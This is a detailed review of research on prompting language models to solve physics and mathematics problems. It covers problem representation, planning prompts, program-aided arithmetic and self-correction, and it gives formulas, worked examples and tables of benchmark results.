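One of these problems was to find what depth of crude oil would drown a sea duck that floats with 20% of its body under water. ChatGPT asked for the missing densities, and when told to estimate them, it chose 850 kg/m³ for the oil and 950 kg/m³ for the duck. But the duck's density can be calculated from the 20%. A floating body displaces its own weight of water, so the duck must be a fifth as dense as sea water, which is 1,025 kg/m³. That gives about 205 kg/m³. (Wang and colleagues give 260, which doesn't match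 the 20%.) The mistake reverses the answer, because a duck of 950 kg/m³ would sink in the oil, while one of 205 kg/m³ would float with about a quarter of its body submerged, however deep the oil.

A list of knowns and unknowns could have made this error more likely by marking the density as missing. The model also needs to check whether the given facts determine each unknown before it guesses. Recognising that information is really missing is a separate skill. ChatGPT reported needing more information on only two of the 24 problems, and usually filled in the missing details in the others without comment. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model won't request missing information if it can't identify what is missing.

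Wang and colleagues then added "step-by-step" to the prompt. ChatGPT solved three more problems but missed one it had solved before because of a trigonometry error, which raised the total from 12 to 14. The difference was not statistically significant, and ChatGPT attempted each problem only once per prompt, so chance could easily account for it.

One of the new successes involved a coffee cup left on the roof of a car travelling at 10 mph. The driver has to stop slowly enough that the cup doesn't slide off. If μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and roof, the shortest safe stopping time is

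t = v / (μg)

ChatGPT's first answer used a braking deceleration of g, which amounts to setting μ = 1, and gave 0.46 seconds. With the new prompt, it identified μ as missing. The experimenters then told it to make a reasonable assumption, and it used μ = 0.6 to get 0.76 seconds. That instruction may have helped as much as the words "step-by-step", because ChatGPT had not received it the first time.

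These results come from one version of ChatGPT from mid-2023 and are weak evidence about current models. Bralin (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on problems from 20 chapters of an undergraduate textbook, collecting five solutions per problem. But textbook problems include the data needed to solve them, so this test can't show whether reasoning models have become better at filling in missing data.

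### Where models begin

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) covers newer models and a much wider range of problems, using the written reasoning of 16 open models on 10,597 text problems. The models averaged 62.4% on well-structured problems, which have clear goals and known methods, and 57.5% on ill-structured ones, such as design tasks and dilemmas. This gap is far smaller than ChatGPT's, but many of the ill-structured problems have no single correct answer and very few resemble engineering physics.

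GPT-4.1 labelled each solution for 28 kinds of reasoning. Forward chaining, which means working from known facts towards the goal, was the most common first step in solutions to both algorithmic problems (36%) and problems that call for a diagnosis and a remedy (45%). The models therefore started building a solution before representing the problem more often than they started in any other way.

To find out what successful solutions did differently, Li and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of reasoning was associated with a correct answer. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

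NPMI = ln[P(e, c) / (P(e) P(c))] / −ln P(e, c)

Here P(e) is the share of solutions that contain element e, P(c) is the share that are correct, and P(e, c) is the share that contain e and are correct. An NPMI of zero means the element and correctness are not associated. If 40% of solutions contained an element and 60% were correct, 24% would fall in both groups if the two were unrelated. If the actual figure were 30%, the NPMI would be 0.19.

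Li and colleagues built each pattern by starting with the opening element most associated with success, then repeatedly adding the transition most associated with success, up to seven elements. The patterns for algorithmic and diagnostic problems both began with selective attention. Each pattern is a composite, so it's possible that no single solution followed it from start to finish.

Representation also doesn't come first in every successful pattern. On a smaller set of problems that both people and models attempted, the successful pattern for story problems began with forward chaining in both groups. Story problems are ordinary word problems with an underlying formula, much like those in GSM8K, and a separate pass over the facts may add little. The labels also cover only what a model wrote, and it may have picked out the relevant details without writing them down.

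### Turning successful solutions into guidance

Li and colleagues next tested whether models would do better if told to follow the successful patterns. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the pattern for each type of problem into a prompt with named phases, then placed that prompt before the problem. The prompts ranged from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. The steps in the dilemma prompt were to isolate the conflicting values, then generate and organise possible responses, and finally examine the decisive details and check for consistency. Because the prompts cover the whole solution process, the results don't show how much representation contributes by itself.

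Li and colleagues tried the guidance on 15 of the models, with 50 problems of each type per model. For the five strongest models, accuracy rose by 9.7 points on ill-structured problems and 5.9 points on well-structured ones. The five weakest lost an average of 3.6 points across all types. The researchers suggest that following a plan with several phases while solving a problem is itself demanding. There were exceptions, such as an 8-billion-parameter model in the weakest group that gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones.

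The averages hide large differences between problem types. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the eleven types, with standard errors between 2.6 and 4.1 points.

| Type | Example | Five strongest models | Five weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Solving a quadratic equation | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Story | Finding a distance from speed and time | +7.2 | −1.2 |
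| Rule-using | Proving a theorem | +9.2 | −3.2 |
| Troubleshooting | Debugging code | +5.2 | −8.0 |
| Design | Designing a bridge | +2.0 | −6.4 |
| Case analysis | Recommending a policy | +8.4 | +5.6 |
| Dilemma | Resolving an international conflict | +18.8 | +3.2 |

The 9.7-point gain is an average across design, case analysis and dilemmas. Without dilemmas, the average would be 5.2 points, slightly less than the gain on well-structured problems. This experiment therefore gives no reason to expect guidance to help more with technical problems when they are ill-structured. Design is the ill-structured type closest to engineering, and its gain is smaller than its standard error.

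The dilemma result also depends the most on the judge. GPT-4.1 graded every answer by comparing it with a reference. If a problem had a known answer, that was the reference, and the judge mainly had to check whether the model's answer matched it. Otherwise the reference was a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. The guidance may have led models to cover a dilemma the way Claude would, and GPT-4.1 may have rewarded the resemblance. It may also have preferred answers that were more thorough or better organised but no wiser. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing evaluations of such tasks don't reliably measure what a model can do. References from a different model, or human graders who didn't know which answers came from guided models, would help settle whether the 18.8 points are real.

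The gains on story and rule-using problems are less exposed to this issue, insofar as their answers can be checked. They are large enough to take seriously, but the baseline prompt gave only the problem, with no guidance. Li and colleagues did not try an equally long prompt with the phases in a different order, so the improvement could come from the extra instructions rather than from the order found in successful solutions. The "strongest" models were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

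## Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Once a model has represented a problem, the simplest structured prompt for choosing a strategy and carrying it out is an instruction to make a plan and follow it. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this instruction as a replacement for "Let's think step by step".

"Plan-and-Solve Prompting" examines the mistakes a model makes with the older prompt, "Let's think step by step." With that prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) gave wrong answers to 46 of 100 GSM8K problems. It had skipped a step in 12 of them, and a model that lists its subtasks first should be less likely to do that.

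The plain version tells the model to "first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", then "carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step". The extended version adds instructions to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals", calculate intermediate values, pay attention to arithmetic and common sense, and show the answer.

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra questions, and the four sets other than AQuA and GSM8K have easier word problems.

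| Problems | "Let's think step by step" | Plain plan | Extended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| AQuA | 38.9% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| SVAMP | 69.9% | 72.0% | 75.7% |
| MultiArith | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| AddSub | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| SingleEq | 88.1% | 89.2% | 94.7% |

These gains over free-form reasoning are small. The plain plan's 1.8-point gain on GSM8K is about 24 of 1,319 questions, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The plain plan scored higher on all six sets, which is more persuasive. The extended plan also gained between 1.6 and 10.4 points on four sets of commonsense and symbol-manipulation questions.

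Small changes in wording affected accuracy by almost as much as adding the plain plan did. On AQuA, three versions of the extended prompt asked the model to "devise a plan", "devise complete plans" or "make a complete plan", with a few other small changes. They scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%. The table shows the best of them, and choosing a prompt by its score on the test questions favours wordings that did well on them by chance. When the prompt left out the plan and only told GPT-3 to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 50.5%, about six points below the baseline.

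Wang, Xu and colleagues also sorted the errors on their 100 GSM8K problems:

| Prompt | Misunderstanding | Missing step | Calculation | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 27 | 12 | 7 | 46 |
| Plain plan | 26 | 10 | 7 | 43 |
| Extended plan | 27 | 7 | 5 | 39 |

Missing steps became rarer, as intended, but the counts are too low to tell by how much. The plain prompt did not reduce calculation errors, and neither version reduced misunderstandings, which were already the most common errors. Under the plain prompt, 90 of 100 solutions contained a plan, so GPT-3 was generally following the instruction.

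Sampling more solutions helped far more than planning. With ten solutions per problem and a majority vote, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 70.7% for "Let's think step by step" and 73.7% for the extended plan. The vote added about 14 points and the plan about 3, although voting takes ten times as much computation.

The plan instruction looked weaker on later models. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) tested it on PaLM 2-L, which scored 59.0% on GSM8K with the plain version and 60.5% with the extended one. Prompts found by automatic search did much better. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" reached 80.2%, and a prompt found by *Promptbreeder*'s own search method, little more than the word "SOLUTION", reached 83.9%. The comparison is uneven because the search could use training problems from GSM8K. But neither prompt names a phase, so PaLM 2-L could evidently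 do well without a plan instruction. Plan-and-Solve made almost no difference with the Qwen3 reasoning models that Struppek and colleagues tested in 2025.

### Letting the model choose its own structure

Plan-and-Solve gives every problem the same instruction. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Discover*, instead had the model assemble instructions to suit the task. It starts with 39 short descriptions of ways to reason, such as simplifying the problem or questioning its assumptions, and then works in three steps:

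1. **Select.** The model picks the descriptions that look useful for the task.
2. **Adapt.** It rewrites them to be more specific. For arithmetic, breaking a problem into sub-problems might become calculating each operation in order.
3. **Implement.** It turns them into a form with labelled blanks, using a form that a person wrote for another task as a guide.

The model then solves the problem by filling in the blanks. For the sled, the form might have blanks for the forces, the pull as a function of the angle, and the angle that minimises the pull. One form usually works for a set of similar problems, so the three extra calls are needed only once per set. Competition mathematics problems are too varied to share a form, so the model built a new one for each problem.

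On 200 problems from MATH, the results were as follows.

| Prompt | PaLM 2-L | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 45% | 70.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 42% | 71% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 49% | 70% |
| Self-Discover | 50.5% | 73% |

Self-Discover leads free-form reasoning by four problems with GPT-4 and Plan-and-Solve by three with PaLM 2-L. It did far better on a test of social reasoning, where the model has to infer what people believe and decide who needs help, raising GPT-4's score from 52% to 85%. Choosing an approach may help less with a mathematics problem than with a story about people because the mathematics problem already indicates how to approach it.

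Later work found that the form reduced accuracy. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025) kept the selection and adaptation steps but had the model write its plan in ordinary prose. On 200 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 75.5% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 67.5% to 76.5% for Mistral Large. Both increases are larger than any gain in the table above. The study didn't include a plain step-by-step prompt, so it is unclear whether the prose version is more accurate than free-form reasoning.

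They also compared a shared plan with one chosen separately for each problem. On the social reasoning test, where the problems are very similar, Llama scored 100% with one shared form and 78.9% with separate prose plans. On 27 more varied tasks, separate prose plans scored slightly higher than one form per task, by 0.7 points for Llama and 3.5 for Mistral. A fixed plan has an advantage when it fits all the problems, because choosing a new plan each time gives the model more chances to choose badly. The shared form also had ten sample problems to draw on, unlike the separate plans.

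### Whether planning or execution fails

A planning prompt can correct many errors if models mostly choose the wrong strategy, but very few if they choose well and then make mistakes carrying it out. Zhou and colleagues had human annotators check the forms that PaLM 2-L built for the MATH problems, counting a form as correct if an expert could solve the problem by following it. The annotators judged 87.5% of the forms correct and traced 74.7% of the model's failures to calculation errors. These percentages are consistent with 25 faulty forms and 74 calculation failures among the 99 problems that the model got wrong. If so, the model solved none of the problems with a faulty form and only 101 of the 175 with a correct one.

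Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came to the opposite conclusion on GSM8K. They first measured how often each model evaluates a single arithmetic expression correctly. If that probability is p and a problem needs n calculations, the chance of getting them all right is

pⁿ

Llama 2 7B evaluates 85.5% of expressions correctly, so it should get every calculation right in 62.5% of problems that need three. Averaging this probability over all the problems in GSM8K gives 58.3%, the accuracy the model would reach if its only mistakes were arithmetic. It actually solved 26.8% of the problems.

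They then gave the weaker models plans written by GPT-4 with the calculations left out.

| Model | Limit set by arithmetic | Own reasoning | With GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 59.5% | 36.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.3% | 26.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.8% | 38.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.4% | 77.3% | 89.2% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 90.5% | 86.1% | 90.4% |

With GPT-4's plans, most of the models came close to the limit, and Qiu and colleagues concluded that planning was the bottleneck. But GPT-4 had to understand each problem before planning, so its plans also corrected misreadings. A model prompted to write its own plan also doesn't have GPT-4's to follow. When Qiu and colleagues trained three models to write plans themselves, Llama 2 improved from 27.7% to 31.3%, while the stronger Llama 3 and Qwen2 did slightly worse than before training.

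A supplied plan can also do harm. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) tests plans on a diffusion language model, which fills in its whole answer over several passes instead of token by token. On GSM8K, plans from a stronger model raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 86.9%, but plans with a wrong strategy lowered it to 59.3%. Plans with their contents shuffled still raised accuracy by 4.4 points, so some of the benefit seems to come from the vocabulary. Of the remaining failures, 59% had a correct plan but wrong arithmetic.

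Qin, Park and colleagues also found execution to be the main weakness in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025). They collected 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each solution contained all the essential steps of a reference solution and, if it did, whether the Qwen model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, and execution improved much more steeply with size than planning did.

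They then trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Training mainly improved execution. The 1.5-billion-parameter model made fewer elementary mathematical and logical mistakes, but about as many errors in high-school mathematics as before. It improved most on test problems it had already solved about 60% of the time, and training didn't enable it to solve any test problems it couldn't solve before. Qin and colleagues attribute this limit to poor planning. That seems inconsistent with the high planning scores, unless the problems that remain unsolved are the few for which the models had no valid plan.

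The disagreement between these experiments is partly about what counts as planning and what counts as execution. Suppose a model solves the sled problem by balancing the forces, solving for the pull and minimising it, but wrongly writes N = mg. All the essential steps are there, so Qin and colleagues would probably count this as an execution error. The arithmetic is correct, so Qiu and colleagues' method would count it as a planning error. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) defines planning as extracting the variables and stating how they are related, which would also make it a planning error. A prompt writer who knows only that "execution" is the bottleneck can't tell whether to ask for more careful algebra or a better force diagram.

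The errors a model makes also depend on the type of problem. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, a model in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) often made calculation errors with either three or four numbers, but made planning errors much more often with four than with three. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) tested models on AIME questions that had been turned into stories or given extra conditions. About 80% of the errors by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B were in turning the text into mathematics. However, the analysis included only questions that the same model had solved in their original form, which excluded most of those with calculations too hard for it. Formulation errors would therefore make up a smaller share in an ordinary test.

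### Scoring each skill separately

Instead of sorting errors afterwards, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, wrote a separate test for each of Pólya's phases. They started from 2,000 problems, ranging from simple word problems to AIME questions, and scored 22 models on four tasks:

- **Understanding.** The model sorts the information in the problem into a template, and two other models judge the result.
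- **Reasoning.** It translates the problem into a formal language, and a program called a solver calculates the answer.
- **Arithmetic.** It solves a version of the problem that contains only numbers and variables.
- **Revision.** It identifies the errors planted in a solution and then corrects them.

The table shows six of the models. The last column is their accuracy on the original problems.

| Model | Understanding | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Revision | Final answer |
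|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 66.9 | 94.5 |
| o3 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 98.5 | 71.5 | 91.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.9 | 74.2 | 98.1 | 57.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 73.3 | 45.7 | 59.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.9 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6 | 9.1 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 45.2 |

The two top-scoring models, both reasoning-focused models from OpenAI, had little room to improve in understanding or arithmetic, and revision was by far their weakest skill. GPT-4.1 understood the problems equally well but did badly on arithmetic. Its accuracy fell below 10% with nine-digit numbers, while o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, still did well.

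Some of these scores depend on more than the skill they are meant to measure. Llama 3.1 8B got 45% of the final answers right but only 9% of the formal translations, so it may simply have been bad at writing the formal language. It also beat GPT-4.1 at arithmetic, which is hard to believe. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 72B may have answered with little written working. The much older Qwen1.5 72B scored 86.1% on GSM8K in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, so Qwen2.5 72B's final-answer score of 41% is unlikely to reflect what it can do when it reasons freely.

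Hou and colleagues also calculate an All-Pass Score, the share of problems on which a model passes all four tasks. The highest is o3's 64.9%, compared with 91.4% for its final answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is 57.9%, slightly higher than its revision score, which should be impossible because revision is one of the four tasks. The discrepancy is small, but it's a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

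Scoring each phase separately can show which one is worth adding to a prompt. When Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B to revise its arithmetic, its final accuracy rose by 11.8 points. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 1.3 points when they told it to revise its reasoning, probably because it was very bad at finding errors.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

A correct plan can't repair bad arithmetic, because it tells the model which calculation to do without making the model any better at doing it. Suppose a model finds the right plan with probability q and each of its n calculations is correct with probability p. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its accuracy is

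A = q × pⁿ

With q = 0.8, p = 0.95 and n = 10, the model solves 48% of problems. Always choosing a correct plan would raise this to 60%, and making no arithmetic errors would raise it to 80%. A plan also doesn't ensure that a model uses the results it has already found. On the Olympiad problems, for example, GPT-4o failed to use its earlier intermediate results.

In program-aided prompting, the model writes its solution as code, and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, used solved examples to show the model how to do this. The examples contained code but no final answers, since the model no longer has to produce one. For the sled, it might write:

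```
mu, m, g = 0.3, 20, 9.81
theta = atan(mu)
F = mu * m * g / (cos(theta) + mu * sin(theta))
```

The interpreter returns 56.4 N. If the model had left out the lift and written a program for a horizontal pull, the interpreter would have returned 58.9 N just as reliably. In the formula above, p is now close to 1, but accuracy is still limited by q, which now also includes the chance of writing the plan correctly as code.

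Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time, solved 65.6% of GSM8K problems with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting and 72.0% when it wrote programs instead. On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues compared Codex's written reasoning on the two sets and found it nearly identical in 16 of 25 cases, so arithmetic was the main problem but not the only one. A program also uses implausible numbers as given, such as those in the problem about Janet's ducks.

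The interpreter was responsible for most of the gain. When Codex wrote similar code but had to work out the result itself, it scored only 23.2% on GSM8K. The wording of the code also mattered. On two other reasoning tasks, replacing meaningful variable names with random characters and removing the comments made the method worse than chain-of-thought prompting. Meaningful names don't change how the interpreter runs the code, but they help the model keep track of what each quantity stands for.

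Models that already calculate well have less to gain from writing a program. Most of the reasoning models in *SMART* got about 98% of the arithmetic right without one, although that test mostly covers short calculations. Models can also differ in how well they use code. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) added Python to a few-shot prompt for college-level science problems. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 43.2%, but the newer GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 39.5% to 28.5%.

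### Fewer errors of one kind, more of another

The overall scores don't show changes in the kinds of mistakes models make. Wang, Hu and colleagues hired two students to find the errors in GPT-3.5's solutions and used the students' notes to define ten skills, from calculation to spatial perception. GPT-3.5 then labeled each wrong solution with one missing skill. Human reviewers discarded about 20% of these labels.

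Without examples, asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step had mixed effects:

| Missing skill | No reasoning instruction | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 29.0% | 13.6% |
| Causal reasoning | 18.3% | 32.2% |
| Breaking down the problem | 18.3% | 25.4% |

Solved examples then reduced causal errors by 12.8 points but increased other errors, including those in breaking down the problem. Adding Python to the examples reduced calculation errors from 14.5% to 6.2% but introduced mistakes in translating the solution into code.

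Step-by-step reasoning may not have made GPT-3.5 worse at causal reasoning, even though more of its errors were labelled as causal, because each wrong solution has only one label. If a solution contains both a bad causal assumption and a calculation error, and is labelled as a calculation error, correcting the arithmetic changes the label to a causal error but leaves the answer wrong. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 12.2%, so many of the "new" causal errors may have been present already. Step-by-step reasoning did lower GPT-4's overall accuracy, from 33.8% to 28.5%, which relabelling can't explain.

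One of the chemistry problems shows how a program can replace one error with another. It asks how much energy a black body at 298 K, about room temperature, emits at 450 nm (blue light) compared with 700 nm (red light). The ratio is

(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

where λ₁ is the blue wavelength, λ₂ the red one, T the temperature, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. The answer is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Reasoning in words, GPT-4 chose the right formula but miscalculated and got 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. With Python, it put λ₁ in the wrong place, and the program returned 3.95 × 10³³. That would mean an object at room temperature gives off vastly more blue light than red.

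## Checking the answer

A quick look at the program's result would have been enough to catch the error, but not to catch GPT-4's other wrong answer, 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is about twice the correct value and looks just as believable. How much a checking phase helps therefore depends on what the model does in it.

### Rereading and testing

A model can reread its solution, which gives it nothing new to compare the solution with. Or it can run a test whose result might contradict the answer:

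- **Units.** Does the formula have the units of the quantity asked for?
- **Limiting cases.** Does it give the right result at an extreme value where the answer is obvious?
- **Substitution.** Does the answer satisfy the original equations?
- **Second method.** Does a different route lead to the same answer?
- **Running code.** Does a program give the same result?

Suppose a solver forgets that the rope lifts the sled and gets F = μmg/cos θ. This formula passes the units test, because μ and cos θ have no units and mg is a force, but checking a limiting case reveals the error. At 90° the rope points straight up and has to carry the sled's whole weight, 196 N. The correct formula gives exactly mg at that angle, while the wrong one gives a force that grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°.

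Substitution is less reliable here. The solver's final answer, a horizontal pull of 58.9 N, satisfies both force balances because a horizontal rope lifts none of the sled's weight. That pull would keep the sled moving at constant speed, but so would a smaller one angled upward. Testing the formula at another angle is a better check. At 16.7°, the formula gives a pull of 61.5 N, with a horizontal component of 58.9 N. But the rope now carries 17.7 N of the weight, which reduces friction to 53.6 N, so the forces don't balance. The solver will notice this only by working out the vertical balance from scratch, because copying N = mg from the solution gives a friction of 58.9 N, which matches the horizontal component.

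Limiting cases can also show where a correct formula stops applying. In the Olympiad version of the problem, the sled goes up a slope at angle α to the horizontal. The official solution, which Tschisgale and colleagues reprint, gives the smallest pull as

P = mg(sin α + μ cos α) / √(1 + μ²)

On a vertical slope the formula gives mg/√(1 + μ²), which is less than the sled's weight and so could not hold it up. The formula fails because the normal force becomes negative once tan α exceeds 1/μ, as if the slope were pulling on the sled. For μ = 0.3 that happens at about 73°, a limit that the official solution omits.

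An experiment on speech transcripts, rather than technical problems, shows how much new evidence can matter. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model corrected its own transcripts with or without the audio. Working from the text alone, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the correct transcripts, depending on the collection. For example, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it introduced errors into only 1% to 3%, but it also fixed slightly fewer mistakes.

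### When checking pays

Let a be the share of problems that a model answers correctly at first. Suppose checking repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so repairs add (1 − a)r to accuracy and spoiled answers subtract as:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − as

If a = 0.8, r = 0.2 and s = 0.05, repairs add four percentage points and spoiled answers take away four, so the change is zero. In general, the two effects cancel when

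a = r / (r + s)

Checking helps below this accuracy and does harm above it. The second column of the table keeps r at 20% and s at 5%, and the third column shows the r needed to break even.

| Accuracy before checking | Change in accuracy | Repair rate needed if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 points | 5% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | −2.5 points | 45% |
| 95% | −3.75 points | 95% |

The same checking procedure can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the formula is exact for any set of problems on which someone has counted the repaired and spoiled answers. At 95% accuracy, r has to be 19 times s for the check to break even, so a check that spoils more than about 5.3% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) derives an equivalent threshold for financial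 questions and concludes that an error doesn't by itself make a repair worthwhile.

The rates r and s also depend on the procedure and the evidence. A second solution is new evidence, but it can be worse than the first. Reitich had models solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution, a kind of second method. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

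### The 2023 experiments

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains, including about seven points on GSM8K. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that those gains depended on using the correct answers, which a user wouldn't have, to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the model couldn't change it. This sets s to zero in the formula, so accuracy can't fall.

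Huang and colleagues removed this help. They asked each model for an answer, then a review of that answer, then a new answer based on the review. Each model did the last two steps twice. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

| Model | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Correct answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
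| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 in the first round. As Reitich notes, only nine of its answers were wrong at the start, so it must have changed at least 8 right answers to wrong ones, and 17 if it corrected all nine errors. Llama 2 was a poor checker, since it changed at least 37 of its 124 right answers to wrong ones.

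Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models' inability to judge their own reasoning. The wording of the review prompt also mattered. Llama 2's accuracy fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. Asking a model for problems may make it more likely to report them.

One round of self-correction takes three calls. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues used three calls to get independent answers and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

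### What has changed since

Self-correction now helps more often than it did in 2023. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 28 open models to reconsider their GSM8K answers, and accuracy fell for only ten of them. The table shows one general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two reasoning models. The last column gives the initial accuracy at which revision would neither help nor hurt, given how often each model corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones.

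| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points | 91% |

The reasoning models spoiled a much smaller share of right answers than Llama 2 did. But Phi-4 was already slightly above its break-even point, so even a 2.5% spoil rate was too high. A 1,024-token limit cut short about half of Phi-4's first attempts, which is a large caveat to its result.

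The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B is hard to take at face value because its first-answer accuracy of 17.4% is very low for this model, which scored 45% on the harder mix of problems in *SMART*. The second pass may have mainly given it another chance to reason or to write its answer in a readable form. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that much apparent self-correction occurs because the scoring program can find the second answer but not the first, even if the reasoning hasn't improved. In that study, forcing models to state an answer from reasoning they had already written removed a median of 71% of the excess gain attributed to self-correction.

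Losses also occur in technical subjects. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models without extended reasoning changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 233 wrong answers. In about 70% of the newly wrong answers, the model had criticised a correct solution for a nonexistent error. The loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. The formula would give a larger loss on easy questions if the rates were similar for both, because models start with more right answers there.

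Checking works much better on problems whose answers are easy to test. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which a model must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. The second prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one, which is a substitution check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

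Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy also rose, from 11% to 13.5%, on difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge. But it changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Guessing again would produce much the same pattern. Accuracy rose because the model had so few right answers to lose, so the gain is little evidence that it can check its answers.

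Finding errors seems harder for models than fixing them. In *SMART*, Hou and colleagues scored the two separately, using solutions with planted errors. OpenAI's o3 correctly identified the errors in 78.6% of the solutions and then corrected 91.0% of those. For GPT-5, the figures were 71.7% and 93.3%. Because every solution contained an error, the test doesn't measure how often a model would object to a correct one.

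*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models also make errors that are harder to repair. If so, r would fall as a rises, and both changes would make checking less attractive.

### Checks that reasoning models make unprompted

Reasoning models check their work without being told to. *CoThink* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a general-purpose model of the same size on 30 AIME questions. The reasoning model solved 21, including all five that the general-purpose model solved. It typically solved the other 16 by going back and correcting a mistake, which the general-purpose model didn't do.

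However, most of this checking does not change the answer. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), more than 90% of the reflections that followed a first candidate answer in mathematics problems confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These findings fit Fan and colleagues' result if useful corrections mostly happen before the model reaches its first complete answer. A few late corrections could also matter a great deal on a hard exam.

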